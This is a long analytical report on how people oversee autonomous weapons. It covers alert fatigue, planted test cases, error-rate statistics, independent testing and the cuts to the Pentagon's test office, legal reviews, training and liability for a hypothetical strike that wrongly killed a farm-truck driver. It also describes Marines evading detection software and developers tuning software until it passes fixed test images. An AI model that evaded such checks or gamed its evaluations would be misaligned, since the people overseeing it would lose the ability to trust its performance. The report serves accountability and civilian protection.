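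In a study of two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to different surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This suggests that checklists can work if teams use them properly, despite Ontario's disappointing figures. However, a teaching programme accompanied the checklist in Norway too.

A weapon crew could make false ticks less likely by reading the checklist aloud and having a named person answer each item. An army could also send observers to watch a sample of launches, because it could not detect the problem that Levy and colleagues found from the ticks in a log.

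### How prompts fail and how designers can respond

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop relying on an automated aid. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians in hospitals overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one.

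A less sensitive warning can prevent more mistakes if operators take it more seriously. Suppose the software labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 20 wrong. A sensitive warning appears for 18 of the wrong labels and 98 of the correct ones, so about five warnings in six are false alarms. If operators take only 40% of the warnings seriously, they will investigate about 7 of the wrong labels. A more selective warning appears for only 14 wrong labels and 20 correct ones. If operators take 90% of these warnings seriously, they will investigate about 13 of the wrong labels.

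These figures are invented, but an army could measure the real ones from its logs. It could then remove prompts that almost never change a decision and interrupt operators only for serious doubts. Removing a prompt has a risk, because it may be meant to catch a rare fault that has not occurred yet.

An operator who presses "confirm" 50 times a day may stop reading the question. Designers can vary the prompts so that a memorised movement no longer works. For example, the system might ask the operator to touch the launch tubes in the picture, which takes little time if the tubes are there. Requiring a written reason is easier to get around, because an operator can type "hostile vehicle" every time.

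Too much variation can confuse operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and recommends consistent design. A weapon's designers could vary the questions but keep the abort button in the same place.

Planted test cases can show whether operators are still looking. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they found them. The planted pictures may also keep screeners alert, because people often overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

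A targeting system could similarly show an operator a recorded picture of a tractor labeled "rocket launcher". If the operator rejects 34 of 40 such labels, the army knows that the operator misses about 15% of errors of that kind. The test must have no connection to a live weapon, and it should not appear while a crew is under fire. If the test pictures look different from real ones, operators may learn to spot them and pay less attention the rest of the time.

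Software can also measure how long an operator reviews each target. If careful operators in trials need at least four seconds to compare two images, a reviewer could ask about approvals that took one second. Operators may respond by waiting four seconds without looking, so the measurement is more useful alongside planted cases. An enforced pause has the same limitation.

If no warning appears, an operator may assume that the software checked for civilians and found none. But the software may not have checked at all, for example because the infrared camera had failed. The screen should distinguish "No people detected" from "Not checked". The experiment with West Point cadets could not measure this kind of mistake, because every participant who had a chance to change an answer had received advice.

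The weapon can also go ahead with an attack if the operator doesn't answer the prompt, as the farm-truck munition did. Its designers could instead make it cancel the attack unless the operator answered. But an enemy could then protect real launchers by jamming the link, and a ship's defences might not have time to wait for an answer. Cancelling by default therefore suits a munition hunting vehicles better than a gun facing incoming missiles.

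The system's advice can itself be wrong. A warning that the weapon is outside the conditions it was tested in may fail to appear because the software has misclassified farmland as desert. A message that no protected sites are nearby may rely on an old map. Designers can reduce the danger by displaying the evidence and its age, as in "No protected sites on a map from March", so that the operator can check it. Testers should also try the prompts with faulty sensors and outdated data.

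An enemy may also trigger warnings deliberately. If crews always wait when the software detects children, fighters could put child-sized dummies beside a launcher. The crew would still be right to look again, since the children might be real, but it would need a way to find out, such as a view from another angle.

### Advice to wait and advice to strike

Wrong advice to wait may let a target escape, but the crew can often reconsider. If the advice to strike is wrong, the crew may kill people who pose no threat, and it cannot undo the strike. Suppose that 100 vehicles have scored about 0.8, and that 70 are launchers and 30 are civilian vehicles, as in the earlier example of model 17. If a second look would identify 80% of the civilian vehicles, waiting for it would save 24 of them.

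Waiting would also give the 70 launchers more time to attack. If an attack by one launcher does as much harm as one mistaken strike, waiting is less harmful unless more than 24 of the launchers, or about 34%, would use the delay to attack. The chance of an attack during the delay might well be below 34% for a parked launcher, but it would be higher for a missile already flying towards a ship. A recommendation to wait is therefore dangerous in the situations for which armed forces first automated their defences.

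Software can often recommend waiting on simple grounds that engineers can test, such as an image that is ten minutes old or a second sensor that nobody has used. Recommending a strike requires identifying the target and assessing whether an attack would be lawful, which is much harder to get right. A recommendation to strike also makes automation bias more dangerous, because an operator who defers to the software will approve strikes it recommends by mistake.

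Arkin's design reflects part of this difference by requiring two people to override a prohibition on firing but only one to stop an attack. A crew could still suffer if it followed bad advice to wait while rockets were landing on its own side. The screen could therefore show the reason for the delay and when it should end, for example "Wait eight seconds for the infrared image".

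## How do performance standards, independent testing and training define proper care?

Investigators need a standard to judge whether the farm-truck operator was careless. If the army required crews over farmland to view every vehicle with two sensors unless they were under fire, the operator broke that rule. The case for such a rule depends on how often the software's "rocket launcher" labels are wrong. If only one in a million were wrong, a second look would waste time, but if two in three were wrong, striking without one would be very hard to excuse. Before anyone can define proper care, someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable, and testers have to find out how often the weapon fails.

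### How much failure is acceptable?

Simpson and Müller base their answer on the tolerance level, which they treat as the reliability that a system morally ought to have. Their argument has five steps:

1. Engineers cannot make any system perfectly safe, because resources are finite and the world is sometimes harsh.
2. Society therefore has to decide how reliable each system must be. It should weigh the cost of building the system, its value, the harm its failures would do and who would suffer that harm.
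3. Nobody is to blame for not doing what morality does not require. If a system is as reliable as it should be and people use it properly, the remaining failures are nobody's fault.
4. Autonomous weapons are engineered systems, so the same holds for them unless something about killing in war demands perfect reliability.
5. Nothing does, as long as the weapons put civilians at less risk than human forces would and engineers have made that risk as small as technology allows.

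If all five steps hold, an army may use a weapon that will sometimes kill civilians by mistake. Simpson and Müller give the example of a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. Blame then depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| Bad design or manufacture made the weapon less reliable than required | The engineers, and probably any official who should have caught it |
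| The authorities set no standard, or one laxer than morality requires | The authorities |
| A commander used the weapon outside its stated conditions | The commander |
| Everyone met the standard and the weapon still killed a civilian | Nobody |

Simpson and Müller think a company selling a useful malaria drug may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even though it did nothing wrong by selling the drug. An army might owe the farmer's family compensation in the last case for the same reason.

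A single strike rarely settles whether a weapon meets its standard. If regulators accept that a drug will cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, they can't judge it by one hallucinating patient without knowing how many others took it. Similarly, a weapon that burns one farm truck may be within its tolerance level or far outside it.

### Civilians never agreed to the risk

People who drive over a bridge accept a small risk to cross the river, but the farmer accepted no risk and gets nothing in return, while the army that sent the munition keeps its own soldiers out of danger. Simpson and Müller compare this to a world like that of *The Wind in the Willows*, where toads drive and everyone else walks. In that world, they say, someone is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian. By analogy, someone should be to blame for every civilian an autonomous weapon kills, so the weapons would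 have to be perfect.

Simpson and Müller reply that the objection compares autonomous weapons with peace, although the civilians are already in a war. Without the weapons, they would face human soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake. A dam creates a new danger for the villagers below it, because it may burst, but they still benefit if it prevents more drownings than it causes. Civilians could reasonably accept autonomous weapons if the weapons likewise prevent more civilian deaths than they cause.

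The reply also has to deal with fairness. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut the deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million of those people to 1 in 100,000. This seems wrong because it makes some people much less safe for the benefit of others. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 deaths. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble the second policy by taking soldiers out of danger and reducing the danger to civilians.

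However, a weapon can make civilians safer on average while putting some of them at greater risk. Suppose that human forces would expose each of 10,000 civilians to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, for 10 expected deaths. The munition halves the expected deaths to five, but half of those are among the 500 people who drive farm trucks, whose risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the drivers have a good objection, so the tolerance level has to protect each exposed group, not only the average civilian.

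An army would also need to know how often its soldiers kill civilians by mistake, and many armies keep poor records of this. Simpson and Müller leave open the problem that weapons that protect an army's own soldiers may make governments more willing to go to war. Halving the risk to civilians in each war would not help them if there were three times as many wars.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose that testers show the munition's software 300 civilian vehicles and it labels none of them a launcher. This does not prove that it never makes the mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

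p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If software makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. Software that mislabels one civilian vehicle in 100 would get through 300 trials without an error about one time in 20. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials to lower it to 0.1%.

Testers can run 3,000 trials on recorded images, but no army will fire 3,000 munitions in a test. The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 images are 30 pictures each of ten trucks, and the software's mistakes depend on the truck rather than the picture, the test amounts to only ten trials. The true error rate could then be as high as 26%.

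### Why most alarms can be false

Even an error rate of 1% may be far too high if real targets are rare. Suppose one object in 200 in the munition's search area is a launcher and the rest are civilian. The software correctly labels 95% of the launchers and wrongly labels 1% of the civilian objects as launchers. The last row of the table assumes a second sensor that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

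| | Launchers | Civilian objects |
|---|---|---|
| In the area | 100 | 19,900 |
| Labelled "rocket launcher" | 95 | 199 |
| Second sensor agrees | 90 | 2 |

Only 95 of the 294 labels, about a third, are right. A munition that acted on every label would attack about two civilian objects for every launcher. Of the labels that the second sensor confirms, about 98% are right, which is a strong reason to require the check that the farm-truck operator skipped. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both sensors might mistake a truck with metal pipes on its roof for a launcher. Even at 98%, the munition would attack two civilian objects for every 90 launchers, about twice the rate in Simpson and Müller's example.

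The same software would look excellent on a test range where half the vehicles are launchers, because 99% of its labels would be right. Scores can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, 70% of the test vehicles that model 17 scored at about 0.8 were launchers. If half of all the test vehicles were launchers, and the model were then used in an area where civilian vehicles outnumber launchers by 199 to 1, there would be 30 × 199 = 5,970 civilian vehicles with that score for every 70 launchers. Only about 1% of the vehicles with that score would be launchers. A crew that knew only the test result could badly overestimate the chance that the vehicle in front of it was a launcher.

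### Why test results may not carry over

The error rate can also change outside the tests. In 2021 a US Air Force general told the trade publication Defense One about experimental software for detecting missiles in sensor images. It had done well on images of a single missile taken at a slant. When the Air Force tried it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

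An enemy will look for such weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes US Marines who spent six days helping engineers train a robot to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Software that fails on 1% of ordinary vehicles may fail every time on one particular disguise, and an enemy who discovers that disguise can put it on every vehicle.

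Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that target-recognition software benefits from retraining on recent battlefield data, but even a small change to the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. Engineers can quickly rerun old tests on each new version if the tests use recorded images. But if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes a test on the same 300 images, passing may show only that it works on those images. Testers therefore need to keep some images hidden from the developers.

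### Who tests, who pays and who can stop a weapon

A maker that runs its own tests can also choose which results to report. If its software has a true error rate of 1% and it runs ten separate tests of 300 trials each, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one test with no errors to show a buyer.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays a tester affects what the tester reports. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories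 cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the source of the money may not explain all the improvement.

With weapons, there is the further problem that the buyer may want good test results as much as the maker does. An armed service that has spent ten years on a munition is reluctant to learn that it attacks farm trucks. In the United States, the services do most of the operational testing, in which military users try a weapon in realistic conditions. A separate Pentagon office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees this testing. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Congress created the Pentagon office in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing, including that of the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

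The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy requires the office to oversee standards for realistic testing, approve operational test plans for major programmes, and judge whether the tests provide enough confidence that failures will be rare and limited. The office also sets standards for the data that programmes collect after a weapon enters service. The services must test autonomous weapons appropriately even if they buy them through a fast-track process. Another official oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. These are similar to Simpson and Müller's tolerance level, but the directive gives no figure for them.

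The Pentagon's test office can refuse to approve a test plan, and by law a major programme cannot enter full production until operational testing is complete, but other officials decide whether to field the weapon. Much of the office's influence has come from publicity. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, the former Pentagon official William LaPlante says that the Air Force's own test centre may lack the clout to get a fault fixed. But the press and Congress took notice when the Pentagon's office published its annual report.

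### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. In his memorandum, he estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
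|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

Other accounts of the audit describe a larger cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts, and the Warren letter gives a starting figure of 126.

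According to GAO, the changes streamlined some processes, but remaining staff said they had to oversee too many programmes, or ones in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They told the auditors that armed forces might now receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Staff who have just lost colleagues may expect the worst, and GAO's summary does not identify a defective weapon that testing missed. Still, a tester with no expertise in electronic warfare would probably struggle to judge whether a munition can withstand jamming.

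Fast-track programmes are a particular concern. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. Office staff told GAO that the services could use the fast-track route to avoid some tests.

The public can also see less of the office's work. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen "operational security", according to POGO, a Washington watchdog group. In mid-August, POGO found that the files were still online without links to them, and posted its own copies. Congress had long received public versions that left out details that would help an enemy, such as the exact kind of jamming that defeats a weapon.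 Without these versions, outsiders have a harder time finding out whether a weapon failed its tests.

Congress has tried to protect the office by requiring the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, to request enough money for the director to do the job. In their August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross said that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and asked it to reverse the cuts. An earlier letter from Warren's office cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system. The Pentagon has said the cuts resulted from an internal review. In June 2026, the office was still analysing how many staff it needed.

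### Weapons reviews

After testers establish what a weapon does, lawyers must decide whether it may be used. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. They distinguish these legal reviews from the approval that senior officials must give to many autonomous weapons.

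A weapon that has passed legal review can still be used unlawfully. A munition might be acceptable over empty desert but not over farmland, where two-thirds of its alarms are false. If the reviewers write that limit into their approval, a commander who launches over farmland cannot easily claim ignorance of it.

Software updates make it unclear how long an approval lasts. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons. A modified weapon also needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. Someone therefore has to decide whether an updated model differs substantially from the approved one. A sensible test would be whether it makes different mistakes, since the size of a code change might not match its effect on false alarms.

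Some reformers want to speed up reviews by cutting rules. Wood and Hamilton warn that many rules that seem needless exist because of past accidents, some of them fatal. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review happens during development. If lawyers first see a weapon when it is almost finished, they may find that an early mistake has left a defect in every later version, and fixing it then is expensive.

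The proposal's weakness is that companies could choose when to ask for advice, and an adviser who had spent a year helping to design a munition might be reluctant to condemn it. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by giving the final decision to lawyers who had no part in the design. In a December 2025 report, GAO similarly recommended involving testers early, testing repeatedly and getting continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five, but according to the Warren letter, it had acted on none of them by August 2026.

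### What crews must know

Crews need the testers' results in a form they can use. The farm-truck crew should have known that the software confuses farm machinery with launchers, that most of its alarms over farmland are false, and how to recognise a failing camera. The way error rates are presented also affects how well people understand them. In a 1998 study by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, doctors had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. They reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when given percentages, and in 46% when given numbers of patients. "Of every 294 alarms, 95 are launchers" may therefore be better training material than "The false-alarm rate is 1%."

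Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, the services must certify that operators have learned a weapon's capabilities and tactics well enough to use appropriate judgement and follow the law and safety rules. The services must also periodically review the training, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions and against an active enemy. These reviews should keep the training up to date, but the directive does not say how often an operator must repeat it, so an operator could have a valid certificate but no recent practice.

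Aviation has stricter rules. American airline pilots, for example, must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Refresher training matters because skills fade. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that people who had not practised for more than a year performed far worse than at the end of their training. Performance declined more on mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical ones. Checking a software label against a blurred image is a mental task that demands accuracy. Crews should also retrain when an update changes which mistakes the weapon makes, even if their last course was a month ago.

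The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task, place and user. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, but a trained marine will keep sand out and clear any that gets into the breech. Wood also mentions missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their path. These missiles are predictable, but a crew that fires one where civilian transmitters are operating is negligent, because it may hit a transmitter while working as designed.

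A simple calculation supports Wood's point. Suppose that a well-trained crew rejects 80% of the 199 false labels in the earlier table, and a poorly trained crew rejects 30%. With the same software, the first crew would strike about 40 civilian objects and the second about 139. Testers should therefore try a weapon with ordinary crews as well as the maker's engineers. But testing every combination of conditions and training soon becomes impractical. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two levels of training make 24 combinations. Each would need 300 clean trials to bring its upper bound to 1%, or 7,200 in total.

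Wood's argument could also help a maker blame the crew for any failure. A standard can prevent this by stating the required training along with the error rate, such as "no more than one false label per 1,000 civilian vehicles, over open desert, with a crew certified in the past six months." If a crew with that certification then has a much higher error rate in those conditions, the maker has to explain why.

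### How logs improve the standards

An army can use logs from real use to check whether a weapon still performs as it did in tests. Suppose the tolerance level allows 1% of strikes to hit the wrong target. After 400 strikes, the army would expect about four mistakes. If it finds nine, the weapon is probably worse than allowed, because a weapon that met the standard would make nine or more mistakes only about 2% of the time. The army could then suspend the weapon and test it again.

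This works only if someone finds out what each munition hit. The log of the farm-truck strike lists the target as a "rocket launcher" until an investigator corrects it, so an army that counts only the mistakes in its logs will think its weapons are better than they are. Visiting the sites of a random sample of strikes would give a fairer estimate, though this may be impossible in enemy territory.

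Testers and trainers can also reuse logged images. Once investigators have identified the farm truck, testers can check whether model 18 still mislabels image 8841, and trainers can show the image to new crews. If developers also use it to train model 18, testers will need pictures of other farm trucks to find out whether the software has learned to recognise them or has only memorised this one. Logs can also show the ratio of civilian vehicles to launchers in an area, so that crews learn what share of alarms will probably be false there.

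Standards should not be based only on what crews usually do, as recorded in the logs. If almost every operator dismisses the infrared prompt within two seconds, the farm-truck operator could claim to have acted like any other member of the profession. Learned Hand, the judge who proposed the Hand formula, rejected that kind of defence in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few other tugs carried radios either, but Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Glancing at an infrared image is also an easy precaution, however many crews skip it, when it raises the chance that a label is correct from one in three to near certainty.

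## Who can be held liable for a negligent strike, and what would a record prove?

An operator who skips an easy check may be careless without being a criminal. Each way of seeking punishment or compensation has its own rule about what someone must have known or intended, so a log that is decisive in one kind of case may be of little use in another. Suppose the strike on the farm truck killed its driver, a civilian.

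| Route | State of mind required | Main obstacle after a careless strike |
|---|---|---|
| War crime under the Rome Statute | Intent, or near-certainty that the attack will hit civilians | The operator thought the truck was a launcher |
| War crime under Additional Protocol I | Intent or, on the usual reading, recklessness | A prosecutor must show that the operator recognised the risk |
| Command responsibility | The commander knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime | A careless subordinate has usually committed no war crime |
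| Military offence | Negligence is often enough | Armed forces decide whether to prosecute their own members |
| Administrative discipline | No fixed requirement | Commanders have wide discretion |
| Civil claim | Negligence, or none for some product defects | Governments and their suppliers are often immune |
| State responsibility | Only what the broken rule itself requires | Few courts can hear the case |

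### War crimes

The log can show that the munition hit the truck and that nobody sent an abort command. This helps establish what caused the driver's death. But legal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out.

Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians differently. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, covers attacks "intentionally" directed against civilians. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that this includes attacks by people who are practically certain that they will hit civilians, even if they do not want to. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions, covers attacks made "wilfully". According to the ICRC's commentary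 and the judgments of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, this includes recklessness but not negligence.

An operator who honestly mistook the truck for a launcher did not intend to attack a civilian. On the usual reading of the Rome Statute, that is a defence even if the mistake was unreasonable. It is also a defence under the Protocol, unless the operator recognised the risk and accepted it.

Suppose the operator knew that only a third of the software's labels over farmland are right, and let the munition dive anyway. Taking a two-in-three chance of hitting something civilian, without a good reason, is reckless. But that chance is well short of practical certainty, so the operator might be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. Some lawyers would extend the Rome Statute to people who foresee a likely result and accept it, but Bo and colleagues describe this reading as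 disputed.

Near-certainty is easier to reach over many strikes than in one. A commander who launches 300 munitions, each with a 1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, can be 95% sure that at least one will. A court probably would not treat this as intent. The commander does not know which strike will go wrong, and artillery commanders have always known that some shells will land in the wrong place.

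The farm-truck case is also difficult because the operator did nothing, and the munition dived because nobody stopped it. According to Bo and colleagues, it is unsettled whether failing to override a weapon can amount to committing a war crime. The Protocol obliges states to act against serious violations that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, but the delegates who drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Neither treaty makes neglecting precautions a war crime in itself, though a prosecutor can use such neglect as evidence of intent. A weapon that attacks by default may therefore expose its operators to less criminal liability than one that waits for them to press "approve", even though attacking by default is more dangerous to civilians.

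For these crimes, the log would mostly help the defence. Entry 1 records an order to attack rocket launchers, and entry 3 records that the software labelled the truck as one, which suggests a mistake. But a log can also expose a commander who uses a weapon's errors to disguise a deliberate attack. Suppose a commander wanted to frighten farmers off their land, and ordered attacks on "rocket launchers" in an area with no enemy forces, knowing the software would mistake farm trucks for launchers. The order would look lawful, but a record of the intelligence and error warnings shown to the commander could reveal its purpose.

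The people who wrote the software are harder to hold liable. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps commit a war crime can be guilty of it only if they helped for the purpose of facilitating it. A programmer who carelessly trained model 17 on too few pictures of farm machinery had no such purpose. Bo and colleagues add that a war crime needs a sufficient link to an armed conflict, and the programmer may have finished the work years before the war began.

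### What the commander should have known

Commanders can be guilty of war crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he or she "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This comes close to punishing negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal required a little more, since the commander had to have information that pointed to the crimes.

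But the lower standard applies only to the commander. A subordinate must still have committed a crime, and an operator who was merely careless has not committed a war crime. The munition cannot count as the subordinate either, because a machine has no criminal intent. Human Rights Watch adds that the commander may have been unable to stop the weapon in time, for example because the enemy had cut the link.

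The law professor Jens Ohlin argues that a commander who controls an autonomous weapon could be criminally responsible for what it does. According to Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Ohlin draws on the Nuremberg trials, which treated bureaucracies as instruments of the leaders who controlled them and gave more weight to that control than to each official's intentions. Dickinson replies that people do not always have meaningful control over complex weapons. Ohlin also accepts that the commander must have been at least reckless, so his argument does not cover ordinary negligence.

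It is also unclear what would count as warning a commander of the danger. Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful strike by one weapon puts a commander on notice about that weapon alone or about every weapon with the same software, and whether one kind of mistake warns of others. Until a commander has had enough warning, a weapon could repeat the same unlawful act without anyone being liable.

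Shared logs could shorten that period by letting headquarters warn every unit quickly. If a commander acknowledged a warning about model 17 and launched over farmland anyway, a prosecutor could charge the commander for their own reckless decision, without finding a guilty subordinate. Bo and colleagues also report the view that using a weapon outside the limits in its legal review or manual can be evidence of what the user knew or intended.

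### The standard of care

Where the law does punish negligence, someone has to decide how much care was due. The United States argued in working papers in 2017 and 2019 that people must decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time. In 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons, and Article 2 takes a similar approach. Whether it was reasonable to rely on a weapon depends on how well the user could expect it to perform, what alternatives they had and how urgent the decision was.

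An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this principle in 1948, when it tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had burned homes across northern Norway as they retreated. Rendulic wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind, but the tribunal acquitted him of the charge over the burning because he had honestly judged the situation as it appeared to him.

Each of the three factors counts against the farm-truck operator. Most of the software's labels over farmland were wrong, the operator could have looked at an infrared image, and almost 38 seconds were left. But the first factor counts only if someone had told the operator about the error rate. Bo and colleagues report that experts disagree about how much users must know. Some want users to understand how the weapon works internally, while others think it is enough to know its likely effects. The second view seems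 more realistic for a soldier, since even the engineers may be unable to explain a particular label.

It can also be unclear what information was "available". The operator never saw the infrared image but could have opened it with one click, so a court could fairly expect them to have looked. The score of 0.81 is a harder case, because the screen did not display it and the operator may have had no way to see it. An army could exploit this by showing its crews less information to limit their liability.

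### Military offences and discipline

Military law covers much of the carelessness that the law of war crimes leaves out. In the United States, a service member who neglects a duty can be guilty of dereliction, with up to 18 months' confinement if the neglect causes a death. Negligent homicide carries up to three years, and simple negligence is enough to convict for either offence. British service law makes it an offence to perform any duty negligently, with a maximum of two years' imprisonment.

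Bo and colleagues note that elsewhere some states treat certain negligent violations as war crimes under their own law, while others only discipline the offender. Soldiers have immunity from ordinary criminal law for killings that comply with IHL. A prosecutor may therefore have to show first that the strike violated IHL, for example because the crew failed to take a feasible precaution.

Without a log, a dereliction case against the operator in the farm-truck example would be weak. Even with a log, a prosecutor would need the unit's procedures to prove that the operator had a duty to check, and the training record to show that the operator had learned how. Under American military law, ineptitude is a defence to dereliction, so an operator who tried to open the infrared image but did not know which button to press would not be guilty.

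Prosecutors can also charge people who were not at the controls. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker after the destroyer's crew became confused about which console was steering the ship, and ten sailors died. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors to use the steering system.

Most careless soldiers never face a court. Dickinson argues that the debate about autonomous weapons has neglected "administrative accountability", meaning inquiries, penalties and reforms within the armed forces and the government. An American commander can reprimand, retrain or reassign an operator, and the services can bar the operator from re-enlisting. A harsher procedure allows a commander to cut the offender's pay or rank without a trial. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan,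 in 2015, sixteen people received such penalties and none faced criminal charges.

Evidence that is too weak for a conviction may be enough for these measures. A U.S. Army investigation can find fault if the evidence shows that fault is more likely than not, whereas a court-martial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a gap in the log leaves some chance that the prompt failed to appear, the operator might avoid conviction but still be removed from the post. An inquiry can also recommend a better prompt without finding anyone at fault.

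This system's weakness is that it depends so much on the people who run it. A commander who praised crews for speed may not want an inquiry into why they hurried. Dickinson acknowledges that investigators may lack independence and that the public often learns little. She suggests a Pentagon directive on which incidents with these weapons call for individual penalties, and wants the process to become more open and independent. She also discusses criticism of the Kunduz inquiry by Eugene Fidell, a military law expert, who would go further and let someone outside the chain of command decide whether to hold a trial.

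### Claims for compensation

The driver's family could try to sue the army, but in the United States they would almost certainly fail. Human Rights Watch identifies three exceptions that preserve the government's immunity: combat activities in wartime, claims that arise in a foreign country, and policy decisions, which probably include the choice of weapon. The farm-truck strike could fall under all three. Even a perfect log would not help, because the court would dismiss the claim before considering who was careless.

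The manufacturer is also protected. American courts reject claims about a weapon's design if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the maker did not hide a known danger from the government. The family's best chance is to show that the last condition was not met. If the company's tests had shown that model 17 confused farm trucks with launchers, and the company had kept this from the army, the test records would help the family much more than the log of the strike.

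Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that contractors share the government's immunity for wartime activities. American courts have since disagreed about whether this immunity protects a contractor that broke the military's own instructions. Even without immunity, the victim's family would have to prove that the weapon was defective. The death alone would not prove this, because IHL permits some incidental civilian deaths and a weapon can cause them while working as designed. The family would probably need expensive experts, and the government could withhold the software or the log by claiming they are state secrets.

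British law leaves slightly more room for lawsuits. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed the families of soldiers killed in Iraq to sue the Ministry of Defence, but it kept the ministry's immunity for high-level policy and decisions in the heat of battle. That immunity would probably cover an operator's choice during a 40-second countdown. A claim that the ministry had trained the crew badly a year earlier might have a better chance, and training records would then be the main evidence. Foreign civilians face further obstacles, including a 2021 law that generally rules out injury claims about overseas operations after six years. If an army deleted its logs after two years, that evidence would be gone well before the six-year deadline.

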